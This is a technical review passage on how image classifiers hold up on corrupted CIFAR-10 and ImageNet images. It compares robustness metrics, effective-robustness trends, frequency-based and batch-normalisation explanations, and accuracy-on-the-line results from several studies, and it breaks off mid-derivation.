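In the first ImageNet-C results, mCE improved considerably from AlexNet to the ResNets, but relative mCE got slightly worse. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer mistakes overall.

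A third measure is the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps on corrupted images, $A_{\text{corrupted}}/A_{\text{clean}}$, which Zhang, Shen and colleagues call "Score". Their ordinary network keeps 88.4% of its clean accuracy over all severities and 77.1% at severity 5.

These comparisons can also conflict with corrupted accuracy when researchers compare two finished networks. In *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, the proposed network is more accurate than the ordinary one at every severity, averaging 61.3% against 59.8%. But its clean accuracy is higher by a wider margin, 75.9% against 71.5%, so its accuracy drops more (14.6 points against 11.7) and it keeps a smaller share of its clean accuracy (81% against 84%).

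The drop and the share kept have a weakness when used to study training. An untrained network is right about 10% of the time on both clean and corrupted images, so its drop is about zero and it keeps about 100% of its accuracy. By either measure, the untrained network would be the most robust checkpoint of a run. Some increase in the drop is unavoidable as a network learns, so the increase matters only if it is larger than usual for networks of the same accuracy.

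### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a score for exactly this comparison. They first collect many networks that use no method aimed at robustness, and plot each one's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on ordinary ones. A curve β fitted to these points predicts accuracy on shifted images from ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of a network f is how far it lies above or below the curve:

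$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big)$$

Here "in" means the ordinary test set and "out" means the shifted one. A typical network scores about zero, and a positive score means the network does better on shifted images than expected from its accuracy on the ordinary test set.

The curve is usually a straight line on a logit scale:

$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = a\,\text{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

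The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1. The scale spreads out accuracies near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large share of the remaining errors, and the line cannot predict an accuracy above 100%. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, also found that a line fitted their data best on this scale. Their shifted images came from CIFAR-10.1, the set of new photographs, so anyone using the score on CIFAR-10-C has to fit a new trend.

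The result is only as reliable as the trend. Taori and colleagues note that the trend may take another form for other shifts and may depend on a network's design as well as its accuracy. The networks used to fit the trend also need to cover the whole range of accuracies under study, so Andreassen and colleagues added some simple models with low accuracy. This coverage is especially important early in training, when a checkpoint may be much less accurate than any finished network.

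Effective robustness can also rise when a network's accuracy falls on both test sets, if it falls by less than usual on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, the change a method makes to a network's accuracy on shifted images. They consider a method useful only if both scores are positive.

### Two checkpoints from one run

Suppose that a network has a clean accuracy of 80% and a corrupted accuracy of 64% early in training, and 95% and 73% at the end. Suppose also that a trend fitted to other networks is

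$$\text{logit}(\text{out}) = 0.5\,\text{logit}(\text{in}) - 0.2$$

For the early checkpoint, logit(0.80) is 1.386. Half of that, minus 0.2, is 0.493, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 62.1%. The actual accuracy is 64%, so effective robustness is +1.9 points. For the late checkpoint, logit(0.95) is 2.944, the predicted accuracy is 78.1%, and effective robustness is −5.1 points. To calculate the divided scores, we assume the reference model has an error of 20% on clean images and 40% on every corruption.

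| Score | Early | Late | Better checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted accuracy | 64% | 73% | Late |
| Undivided mCE | 36% | 27% | Late |
| Divided mCE | 90 | 67.5 | Late |
| Accuracy drop | 16 points | 22 points | Early |
| Relative mCE | 80 | 110 | Early |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 80% | 76.8% | Early |
| Effective robustness | +1.9 points | −5.1 points | Early |

The network gains 9 points of corrupted accuracy but 15 points of clean accuracy, so every score that takes clean accuracy into account gets worse. Effective robustness also depends on the trend used. A flatter trend, with a slope of about 0.27 and a constant of about +0.2, would pass through both checkpoints and give both an effective robustness of zero.

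The meaning of "more robust" therefore depends on the measure. For someone choosing a network to use on corrupted images, corrupted accuracy matters most, and the late checkpoint is better because it makes 27 mistakes per hundred images instead of 36. The other scores are more useful for studying how training changes a network, but a larger drop does not prove that the network has lost an ability. The late checkpoint might still recognise every corrupted image that the early one did, plus some new ones, and show a larger drop because many of the clean images it has newly learned to classify remain difficult when corrupted. Or it might fail on thousands of corrupted images that the early one got right, and make up for them on others. The averages would be the same in both cases, but researchers can tell them apart by comparing the checkpoints' answers image by image.

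## Which corruptions hurt CIFAR-10 classifiers most, and why?

Some corruptions hurt CIFAR-10 classifiers much more than others, which an average over 75 sets of corrupted images doesn't show. Glass blur and noise usually reduce accuracy the most, while a change in brightness barely affects it. Researchers have two partial explanations. One is that networks rely on fine detail, which noise and glass blur destroy. The other is that most networks rescale their internal signals using averages taken from clean images, and those averages don't fit corrupted ones.

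### Damage by corruption and severity

Patel and colleagues report accuracy on each corruption for an ordinary 18-layer ResNet. They trained it on clean images for 40 epochs, in batches of 128, with a learning rate that fell smoothly from 0.1 to zero. They used no random flips or crops, which probably partly explains why its clean accuracy is 86.3% instead of the usual 95% or so. The figures below are averages over all five severities and three training runs.

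| Corruption | Accuracy | Accuracy drop (points) | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 52.3% | 34.0 | 3.0 |
| Impulse noise | 61.9% | 24.4 | 2.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 62.4% | 23.9 | 3.8 |
| Contrast | 64.1% | 22.2 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 67.4% | 18.9 | 0.2 |
| Shot noise | 68.1% | 18.2 | 3.2 |
| Zoom blur | 70.1% | 16.2 | 0.5 |
| Frost | 71.3% | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| Pixelation | 72.5% | 13.8 | 2.4 |
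| Snow | 72.7% | 13.6 | 1.6 |
| Elastic transform | 75.3% | 11.0 | 0.2 |
| Defocus blur | 75.3% | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| Fog | 75.6% | 10.7 | 0.6 |
| JPEG compression | 79.1% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Brightness | 84.2% | 2.1 | 0.2 |

A 50-layer ResNet in the same study gives nearly the same order, and only adjacent corruptions in the table swap places. The order near the top is uncertain because accuracy on noise and glass blur varies by several points between runs of the same training recipe. The order also depends on the benchmark's settings. For example, at severity 1, glass blur already shuffles pixels, while defocus blur leaves most of each pixel's value unchanged.

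More accurate networks are not necessarily better on noise. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested a Wide ResNet, a larger variant of the ResNet. Its clean accuracy was 96.3%, ten points higher than that of Patel and colleagues' 18-layer network. It was also 14 points more accurate on fog and 18 points on contrast, but it did no better on shot noise (67.7%) and was almost 8 points worse on impulse noise (54.3%). The two networks differ in design, size and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of clean accuracy.

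The 18-layer ResNet's average error under corruption is within the range that Hendrycks and colleagues found for their four standard networks in 2019.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) reports damage by severity, averaged over the 15 main corruptions, for a Wide ResNet with standard training. The network came from RobustBench, a public collection of networks. RobustBench's default Wide ResNet has a clean accuracy of 94.8%, according to *Tent Example*, a results page for a method that adapts networks during testing.

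| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.9% | 81.3% | 74.9% | 67.6% | 56.5% |
| Accuracy drop (points) | 7.9 | 13.4 | 19.9 | 27.1 | 38.3 |

The network was only 27.1% accurate on impulse noise at severity 5, the hardest of the 75 conditions. It was at least 90% accurate on brightness at severities 1 to 3 and on fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. Some corruptions lower accuracy much more at severity 5 than at milder levels. Yin and colleagues' network was 96.1% accurate on fog at severity 1, almost the same as on clean images, and 90.7% accurate at severity 4, but only 74.3% accurate at severity 5.

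Networks with similar clean accuracy can also differ a lot under strong corruption. At severity 5, the RobustBench network averaged 56.5% accuracy, while the ordinary network that Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested averaged 73.9%, although its clean accuracy was only one point higher. The second average covers all 19 corruptions, four more than the first, but the extra four can't explain the gap, because the RobustBench network's average would rise only to 65.7% even if it made no mistakes on them.

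### Damage by class

Corruptions hurt some classes more than others. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) examined a 56-layer ResNet with about 93% accuracy on clean images. Its weakest class on those images was cat, about nine points below the average. The network often mistook cats for dogs, and dogs for cats about as often. Under most common corruptions, dog became the weakest class, by a clear margin for frost and pixelation.

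Under Gaussian noise, the network was far more accurate on frogs than on any other class, but it also labelled many noisy images of other things as frogs. High accuracy on one class can therefore be a symptom of failure, since a classifier that labelled every image a frog would get every frog right. Benz and colleagues don't explain this bias towards frogs. Their text also lists eight average accuracies for nine test conditions, so it is unclear which corruption some of the averages belong to.

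### The Fourier account

Yin and colleagues explain the differences between corruptions by spatial frequency, which is how quickly a pattern changes from one part of an image to the next. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixel values, and the Fourier transform rewrites them as a sum of 1,024 standard wave patterns:

$$X = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,U_{ij}$$

Each U is a pattern of stripes, and the number a is its strength in this image. The indices i and j set how many times the stripes repeat across and down the image. Broad stripes have low frequencies and make up overall brightness and large shapes, while narrow stripes have high frequencies and make up fine texture and sharp edges. In photographs, the low frequencies are by far the strongest.

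To find which frequencies a corruption changes, Yin and colleagues subtracted each clean image from its corrupted version and applied the Fourier transform to the difference. For several corruptions, a short calculation shows what to expect. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount σz to each pixel p. The noise therefore changes the strength of each wave by

$$\sum_p \sigma z_p\,U_{ij}[p], \qquad \text{with variance } \sigma^2\sum_p U_{ij}[p]^2 = \sigma^2$$

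because every wave pattern has the same total size, with squares that add up to one. Apart from the effects of clipping, the noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but the photograph is not. Its broad waves are strong enough to stand out from the noise, while its narrow ones are weak and easily drowned.

Low contrast works differently. If the program keeps a share k of each pixel's distance from the average x̄, the difference between the corrupted and clean images is

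$$x' - x = -(1-k)(x - \bar{x})$$

This is a fainter, inverted copy of the photograph itself, so it has the same mix of frequencies, mostly low. For fog, the formula from the benchmark's code gives

$$x' - x = \frac{a\,(m f - x)}{m + a}$$

which combines the cloud pattern f with the photograph, and both consist mainly of broad shapes. Blur removes narrow waves and leaves broad ones almost unchanged, so its difference image consists mostly of high frequencies.

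Yin and colleagues then measured which frequencies a network is sensitive to. They added a single wave to each of 1,000 test images, changing a typical colour value by about 32 levels out of 255, and recorded the error. They repeated this for every wave to map the network's sensitivity. With standard training, the network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. This fits its accuracy losses on corrupted images, which were 42 points for impulse noise and 39 for glass blur, but only 6 for fog.

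It also makes sense for a network to use high frequencies, since they help identify objects in clean photographs. Yin and colleagues trained and tested a network on ImageNet photographs with the low frequencies removed. It could still classify more than half of the test images correctly, using detail that people can hardly see.

In a more direct test, Yin and colleagues removed the fine detail. They trained another Wide ResNet with an input filter that kept only the lowest frequencies, a 15-by-15 block containing 225 of the 1,024 waves.

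| Test images | All frequencies | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 92.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 91.6% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 60.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% |

The filter cut the accuracy drop for glass blur from 39 points to less than 5, so reliance on fine detail seems to account for nearly all the damage from this corruption. The filter helped much less with noise. It should remove about 78% of the energy of noise that is equally strong at all frequencies, yet the network still lost 18 points on shot noise, compared with 29 without the filter. Low-frequency noise must therefore cause much of the harm. Fog and low contrast, which mainly change low frequencies, hurt the filtered network more than the ordinary one.

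### What frequency does not explain

Frequency does not fully explain why fog hurts classifiers, because training on noise with the same frequencies as fog can make a network less accurate on fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added random noise that matched fog's typical strength at every frequency. The network became less sensitive to single low-frequency waves, but its average accuracy on fog fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, and at severity 5 it fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

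Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because more of a photograph's content is in the low ones. Another likely reason is that fog reduces the photograph's contrast as well as adding a pattern, and added noise does not reproduce that loss of contrast.

Frequency also doesn't predict how much damage a corruption does. Brightness and contrast both act mainly on low frequencies, but in the table for the 18-layer ResNet, brightness lowers accuracy by 2 points and contrast by 22. The damage also depends on the size of the change and how it affects the object. Brightening leaves the differences between neighbouring pixels mostly intact, whereas the strongest contrast setting reduces them by 85%.

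Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that an image classifier's sensitivity to particular frequencies depends on the dataset, the training method and the network's design. We therefore can't assume that a network's sensitivity at the end of training was the same at every earlier epoch.

### Batch normalisation and its stored averages

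The second explanation concerns batch normalisation, a step that most modern convolutional networks repeat throughout their layers. Each filter in a layer produces a grid of outputs, called a channel. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales every output z in the channel:

$$\hat{z} = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta$$

Here μ is the channel's mean and σ² its variance, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β. In training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. The program also keeps running averages of both, which the network uses during testing so that its answer for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

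The stored values describe clean images. Adding independent noise of variance s² to each pixel doesn't change the mean output of a filter with weights w, but it increases the output's variance by s²‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This increase is relatively large for a filter that responds to fine detail, because photographs contain little fine detail and the filter's output therefore varies little on clean images. This is one way the two explanations are connected.

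For example, if the stored variance is 1 and the noise adds 3, the outputs have a variance of 4, so they are spread twice as widely as those the next layer received during training. Low contrast narrows the spread. At severity 5, it shrinks the output of a filter that responds only to differences between pixels to 15% of its normal size.

The remedy is to run a batch of corrupted images through the network using that batch's own mean and variance instead of the stored ones. This needs no labels and doesn't change the weights. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, examined the internal outputs of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10-C. With the stored values, corrupted images pushed many outputs outside their training range. Recomputing the mean and variance brought most of them back within it.

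Accuracy also rose when Guha Majumdar and Saha recomputed the values on batches of 200 images. The average over the 75 conditions went from 73.5% to 85.6%, more than half of the way back to the network's clean accuracy. The gain was 26 points for noise, 14 for blur, 7 for digital corruptions and 5 for weather. On impulse noise at severity 5, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 63.7%. They also tested Tent, which recomputes the same values and adjusts γ and β during testing, but it added only about one more point on average.

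Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, replaced the batch normalization means and variances with estimates from 32 corrupted images per condition. This raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points in all eight network designs they tried. In a 20-layer ResNet, replacing only the means raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.3%, while replacing only the variances raised it to 79.3%. This fits the calculation for noise, which changes the variance of a filter's output but not its mean. Replacing both gave only 73.0%, perhaps because 32 images are too few to estimate the means well. In a 56-layer ResNet, replacing both worked about as well as replacing only the variances.

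Most of the benefit came from the early layers. In an 18-layer ResNet, replacing the values in the first third of the network raised accuracy from 73.9% to 83.1%, close to the 84.3% that Benz and colleagues got by replacing all of them. Replacing those in the last third brought no gain. For seven of the eight designs, replacing the first third worked best or nearly best. The exception, a Wide ResNet, did best with the middle third. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to arise early in the network and spread to later layers.

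### What recomputation does not repair

Recomputing the averages corrects the scale of a signal but does not remove the noise. In the example above, noise makes up three-quarters of the variance both before and after rescaling. To estimate how much more a network could achieve, Benz and colleagues trained separate copies of a 20-layer ResNet on individual corruptions at severity 3. The table gives some of their results.

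| Corruption, severity 3 | Stored averages | Recomputed averages | Trained on the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% |
| Shot noise | 46.3% | 63.7% | 88.4% |
| Glass blur | 51.2% | 62.5% | 87.6% |
| Motion blur | 65.9% | 75.6% | 90.4% |
| Contrast | 80.6% | 80.6% | 91.6% |
| JPEG compression | 76.1% | 68.8% | 86.4% |
| Brightness | 90.4% | 82.6% | 91.6% |

The last column shows that noisy images still contain enough information for a network of this size to classify most of them correctly. A network trained only on clean images misses much of that information, even with the right averages. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) take a more optimistic view in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, arguing from their gains on ImageNet-C that shifts in mean and variance explain most of the loss, and that corrupted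 images still contain the features a network relies on. This is only partly true for noise on CIFAR-10-C, because the averages can't explain the 25-point gap between the last two columns.

Part of that remainder may be a change in the shape of the signal's distribution. In *Distribution Mismatch Correction for Improved Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Fuchs, Knoll and Pernkopf (2021) point out that normalisation can only shift and stretch a distribution. Impulse noise changes a few pixels drastically and leaves the rest unchanged, so it is likely to produce a few extreme outputs that no single mean and variance can correct.

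Recomputation can also lower accuracy when the corruption is mild. In the table, accuracy on brightness falls by almost 8 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha used more images and a larger network, and found losses in only 7 of the 75 conditions, all mild brightness, fog, contrast or defocus blur. At the lowest severity of brightness, the loss was 0.8 points.

The method also needs a batch of images that share a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues mixed the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C at random, recomputing the averages barely reduced the error, from 61.1% to 60.9%. If a network updates running averages during use, it needs many consecutive batches to catch up after a sudden change of corruption, according to *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023). Because recomputation uses information from other test images, its scores are not comparable with ordinary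 CIFAR-10-C scores, for which the network classifies each image independently.

The evidence does not show that batch normalisation itself makes networks fragile. Benz and colleagues replaced it with group normalisation, which calculates new means and variances for each image. An 18-layer ResNet then reached 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 73.9% for batch normalisation with stored averages and 84.3% with recomputed ones. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), the differences between networks with and without batch normalisation were about as large as the random error on corruptions other than noise. Schneider and colleagues suggest that networks without it suffer from the same shifts, but that these are harder to correct because they are no longer confined to a few stored numbers.

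The stored averages change during training, along with the filters. If a later checkpoint does worse on noise, its filters may have become more sensitive to noise, or its averages may fit noisy images less well. Researchers can separate these effects by testing each checkpoint twice, once with stored averages and once with recomputed ones.

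## Does accuracy on corrupted images rise with clean accuracy during training?

Accuracy on some corruptions, such as fog, does rise with clean accuracy. But among networks that already classify most clean images correctly, higher clean accuracy barely predicts higher accuracy under Gaussian noise. Most of the evidence comes from comparing many finished networks, and a smaller part from testing the same network after every epoch.

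### Seven ImageNet classifiers

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested whether years of progress on clean photographs had also made classifiers more robust. They used ImageNet-C to evaluate seven networks trained only on clean images.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
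| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

From AlexNet to the 50-layer ResNet, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, while relative mCE rose from 100 to 105. The paper also lists AlexNet's error on each corruption, so we can convert these scores to accuracies. AlexNet classified 56.5% of clean images and about 21% of corrupted images correctly, and the ResNet classified 76.1% and about 39% correctly. Clean accuracy rose by about 20 points and corrupted accuracy by about 18, so the gap between them grew from 35 points to 37.

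The scores behind this average vary widely between corruptions. The ResNet's relative score was 62 for brightness and 79 for fog, so these corruptions lowered the ResNet's accuracy by fewer points than AlexNet's. The score was between 104 and 107 for the three kinds of noise, 126 for glass blur, 132 for JPEG compression and 146 for the elastic transform.

Newer designs also didn't fit the pattern. A 50-layer ResNeXt had a clean error only one point lower than the ResNet's, but a relative mCE of 88.6, and a 101-layer version reached 80.1. DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error than the ResNet (25.6%), but a relative mCE of 92.8. Seven networks were too few to establish a general relationship, and differences between designs don't show what happens to one network as it trains.

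### Hundreds of classifiers on one line

Miller and colleagues looked for the relationship in a much larger collection of about 3,000 classifiers that they trained, 1,895 of them on CIFAR-10. The collection includes many kinds of convolutional network, as well as older methods that work directly on pixel values, such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image according to the most similar training images. For each classifier, they plotted accuracy on a shifted test set against clean accuracy.

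Before plotting, they converted both accuracies to the probit scale. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The probit of an accuracy p is the z for which Φ(z) = p, written Φ⁻¹(p). An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2. Like the logit, the probit spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. The trend is a straight line on this scale:

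$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{corrupted}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{clean}}) + b$$

Miller and colleagues measure the line's fit by R², the share of variation in corrupted accuracy that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means every classifier lies exactly on the line. Fog had an R² of 0.990 across 790 classifiers, and brightness 0.940 across 519. The line also fitted well for snow, frost, defocus blur, the elastic transform and two of the extra corruptions, spatter and saturate. The choice of scale makes little difference for fog, where R² is 0.99 even with ordinary percentages.

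Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted the same kind of line to neural networks from this collection. For fog, the slope was 0.834, the intercept −0.228 and the R² 0.995. For snow, the values were 0.762, −0.289 and 0.974. We can use these lines to calculate the expected accuracy on foggy and snowy images at each level of clean accuracy.

| Clean accuracy | Expected on fog | Drop (points) | Expected on snow | Drop (points) |
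|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.3% | 4.7 | 24.6% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 41.0% | 9.0 | 38.6% | 11.4 |
| 80% | 68.2% | 11.8 | 63.8% | 16.2 |
| 90% | 80.0% | 10.0 | 75.4% | 14.6 |
| 95% | 87.4% | 7.6 | 83.3% | 11.7 |

The fog line also fits networks from other studies. It predicts 75.3% for Patel and colleagues' 18-layer ResNet, which scored 75.6%, and 89.7% for Yin and colleagues' Wide ResNet, which scored 90.0%.

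If a network follows the fog line exactly, its accuracy drop grows until clean accuracy reaches about 75% and then shrinks, but its effective robustness stays at zero.

### One network after every epoch

Miller and colleagues also tested whether a single network follows the line as it trains. They trained ResNets for 350 epochs and measured accuracy after each one. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, the resulting points moved up the same line that fitted the larger collection, with a slope of 0.84 and an R² of 0.99. The same happened on CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10, a test set of ImageNet photographs in the ten CIFAR-10 classes, although each had its own slope.

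Besides the number of epochs, they varied the number of training images (random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000), the depth of the ResNets, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. All of these changes moved classifiers along the same line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on fog. A network that stops training early therefore has about the same accuracy on fog as one trained to the end on fewer images, if their clean accuracies match. For fog, someone choosing between checkpoints of a standard run can take the one with the highest clean accuracy.

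However, fog is the only corruption for which Miller and colleagues describe this test, and it is one of the corruptions with the best fit. A high R² over a wide range can also hide small changes. If clean accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.8 on the probit scale, an R² of 0.99 still allows typical deviations of about 0.07 from the line, which is about 1.4 percentage points for a network with 87% accuracy on fog. A drop of one percentage point in fog accuracy late in training would be hard to see on a plot that runs from 10% to 95%.

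Baek and colleagues tested one 18-layer ResNet every five epochs during training, but on the new photographs of CIFAR-10.1 rather than corrupted images. Plotted against its clean accuracy, its accuracy on these photographs stayed close to a line too. The researchers also measured agreement, the share of images to which two networks give the same answer, which can be calculated without correct labels. For fog, agreement between networks followed nearly the same line as accuracy, with a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. Agreement did not follow a line when accuracy did not.

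This makes it possible to check for a trend without labels for the shifted images. Baek and colleagues used agreement on unlabelled images to estimate accuracy, with an average error of 1.45 points for fog and 1.32 for snow. They also estimated accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 with an average error of about 2.2 points, using only checkpoints from a single run. CIFAR-10-C has labels, so the method is more useful for new kinds of corruption, where a researcher may have only unlabelled images.

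### Corruptions with weak trends

Miller and colleagues also fitted a separate line for each corruption, using only neural networks, most with clean accuracies above 80%. The table gives their results for the 15 main corruptions, and the last column gives the fit for the same corruption on ImageNet-C.

| Corruption | Slope, CIFAR-10-C | R², CIFAR-10-C | R², ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
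| Fog | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Snow | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Elastic transform | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Motion blur | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Defocus blur | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Zoom blur | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Pixelation | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Impulse noise | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Glass blur | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
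| Shot noise | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

An increase in clean accuracy from 80% to 95% is 0.80 on the probit scale. If the less accurate network scores 50% on a corruption, the slopes give an expected gain of about 10 points for glass blur, 6 for shot noise, and less than 1 for Gaussian noise.

The corruptions at the bottom of the table mostly destroy or add fine detail, while those at the top mostly change broad patterns of light. Defocus and motion blur are exceptions, because they also remove fine detail but accuracy on them still follows clean accuracy fairly closely. The overall pattern resembles the one Yin and colleagues found in the damage from each corruption.

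Chance differences between training runs probably explain part of the poor fit. In Patel and colleagues' study, these differences were much larger for Gaussian noise than for brightness. Such random scatter lowers R² but should not flatten the slope, because it is as likely to raise a network's score as to lower it. The slope of 0.02 is therefore stronger evidence than the R² of zero that higher clean accuracy, at this level, does not improve accuracy on Gaussian noise.

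R² also depends on the range of accuracies in the plot, because the same scatter around the line lowers R² more when the range is narrow. Frost has an R² of 0.74 here but at least 0.94 in the full collection, which includes much weaker classifiers, so the scatter could be the same in both cases. Brightness is an exception, with a better fit among neural networks (0.99) than in the full collection (0.94), perhaps because methods that compare raw pixel values react differently to a brighter image.

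The flat line describes only networks that are already fairly accurate. An untrained network can only guess, so its accuracy on noise must rise a great deal at some stage of training. The flat line is consistent with a training run in which accuracy on noise levels off once clean accuracy reaches 80%, but also with one in which it peaks and then declines, if other networks in the collection happen to do better.

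Miller and colleagues write that every corruption has a more linear trend on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but their plots show this for only ten of the 15 corruptions. For noise, the difference is very large. Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C has an R² of 0.85 and a slope of 1.83, so more accurate ImageNet networks do much better on noisy images. The paper does not explain why the two benchmarks differ, but the difference means that the exception for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C should not be treated as a general fact about image classifiers.

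### Rankings of 6,466 network designs

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, found weak relationships between clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images for corruptions in general. They used NAS-Bench-201, a collection of networks for research on automatic network design. Each network repeats a small block with six connections, and each connection performs one of five operations, such as a convolution, an average over neighbouring values or nothing. The 15,625 possible combinations give 6,466 distinct networks. All the networks were trained for 200 epochs with the same recipe, using random flips and crops as the only data augmentation, so differences in training method cannot explain differences in robustness.

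Jung and colleagues tested one trained network of each design on all 75 sets of corrupted images. They ranked the designs by clean accuracy and by accuracy on each corruption at severity 3, and compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of network pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The rankings were "mostly uncorrelated", which Jung and colleagues took as a sign that a network's design strongly affects which corruptions it can handle.

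This seems to contradict the tight line for fog, but a narrower range of accuracies could produce the same result. Suppose networks follow a line with a slope of 0.84 and typical deviations of 0.1 on the probit scale, and accuracies have a bell-shaped distribution.

| Standard deviation of clean accuracy (probit scale) | R² | Kendall's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
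| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

A standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to just under two percentage points for networks with around 90% clean accuracy. If most of the networks are that close together, their ranking mainly reflects small differences and chance, even when there is a clear trend across the whole collection. Kendall's coefficient also counts every pair equally, so a few much weaker networks that follow the trend would barely raise it.

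The range of clean accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. Miller and colleagues tested every corruption on networks of similar accuracy, and R² still varied from 0.99 for brightness to 0.00 for Gaussian noise, so something must differ between the corruptions themselves. Jung and colleagues published their data on NAS-Bench-201, so a researcher could easily check how much of the disagreement there comes from the range by comparing the rankings within narrow bands of clean accuracy and then within wider ones. If agreement increases steadily with the width of the band, the narrow range accounts for much of the disagreement.

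Neither study of finished networks shows whether corrupted accuracy rises with clean accuracy within one training run. If some designs are consistently better on noise than others, a plot of many designs will show wide scatter, even if the checkpoints from each run form a tight curve. Networks could also end training close to a common line after taking quite different routes to it.

### Why added noise can break the trend

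Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical model in which plotting corrupted accuracy against clean accuracy produces a line for some corruptions but not others. The model has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. An image is a list of features x that follow a bell curve around an average of yμ. The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the class from the sign of θᵀx, the weighted sum of the features.

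The answer is correct when yθᵀx is above zero. This quantity has a mean of θᵀμ and a variance of θᵀΣθ, so the classifier's accuracy is

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right)$$

The probit of the accuracy is therefore the average distance between the total and the decision boundary, divided by the typical variation in that total. Now suppose a corruption multiplies every average by α and the whole covariance matrix by γ². The probit accuracy becomes

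$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{corrupted}}) = \frac{\alpha\,\theta^\top\mu}{\gamma\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}} = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{clean}})$$

The weights now affect corrupted accuracy only through clean accuracy. All linear classifiers, including every checkpoint during training, therefore lie on one line with slope α/γ. For example, if the corruption halves the averages without changing the spread, a classifier with 97.7% clean accuracy has 84.1% accuracy on corrupted images, whichever features it uses.

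The paper's theorem also allows the corruption to push the averages in a random direction, for the case in which all features vary equally and independently. With d features of standard deviation σ and a push of size β, the distance from the line is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than
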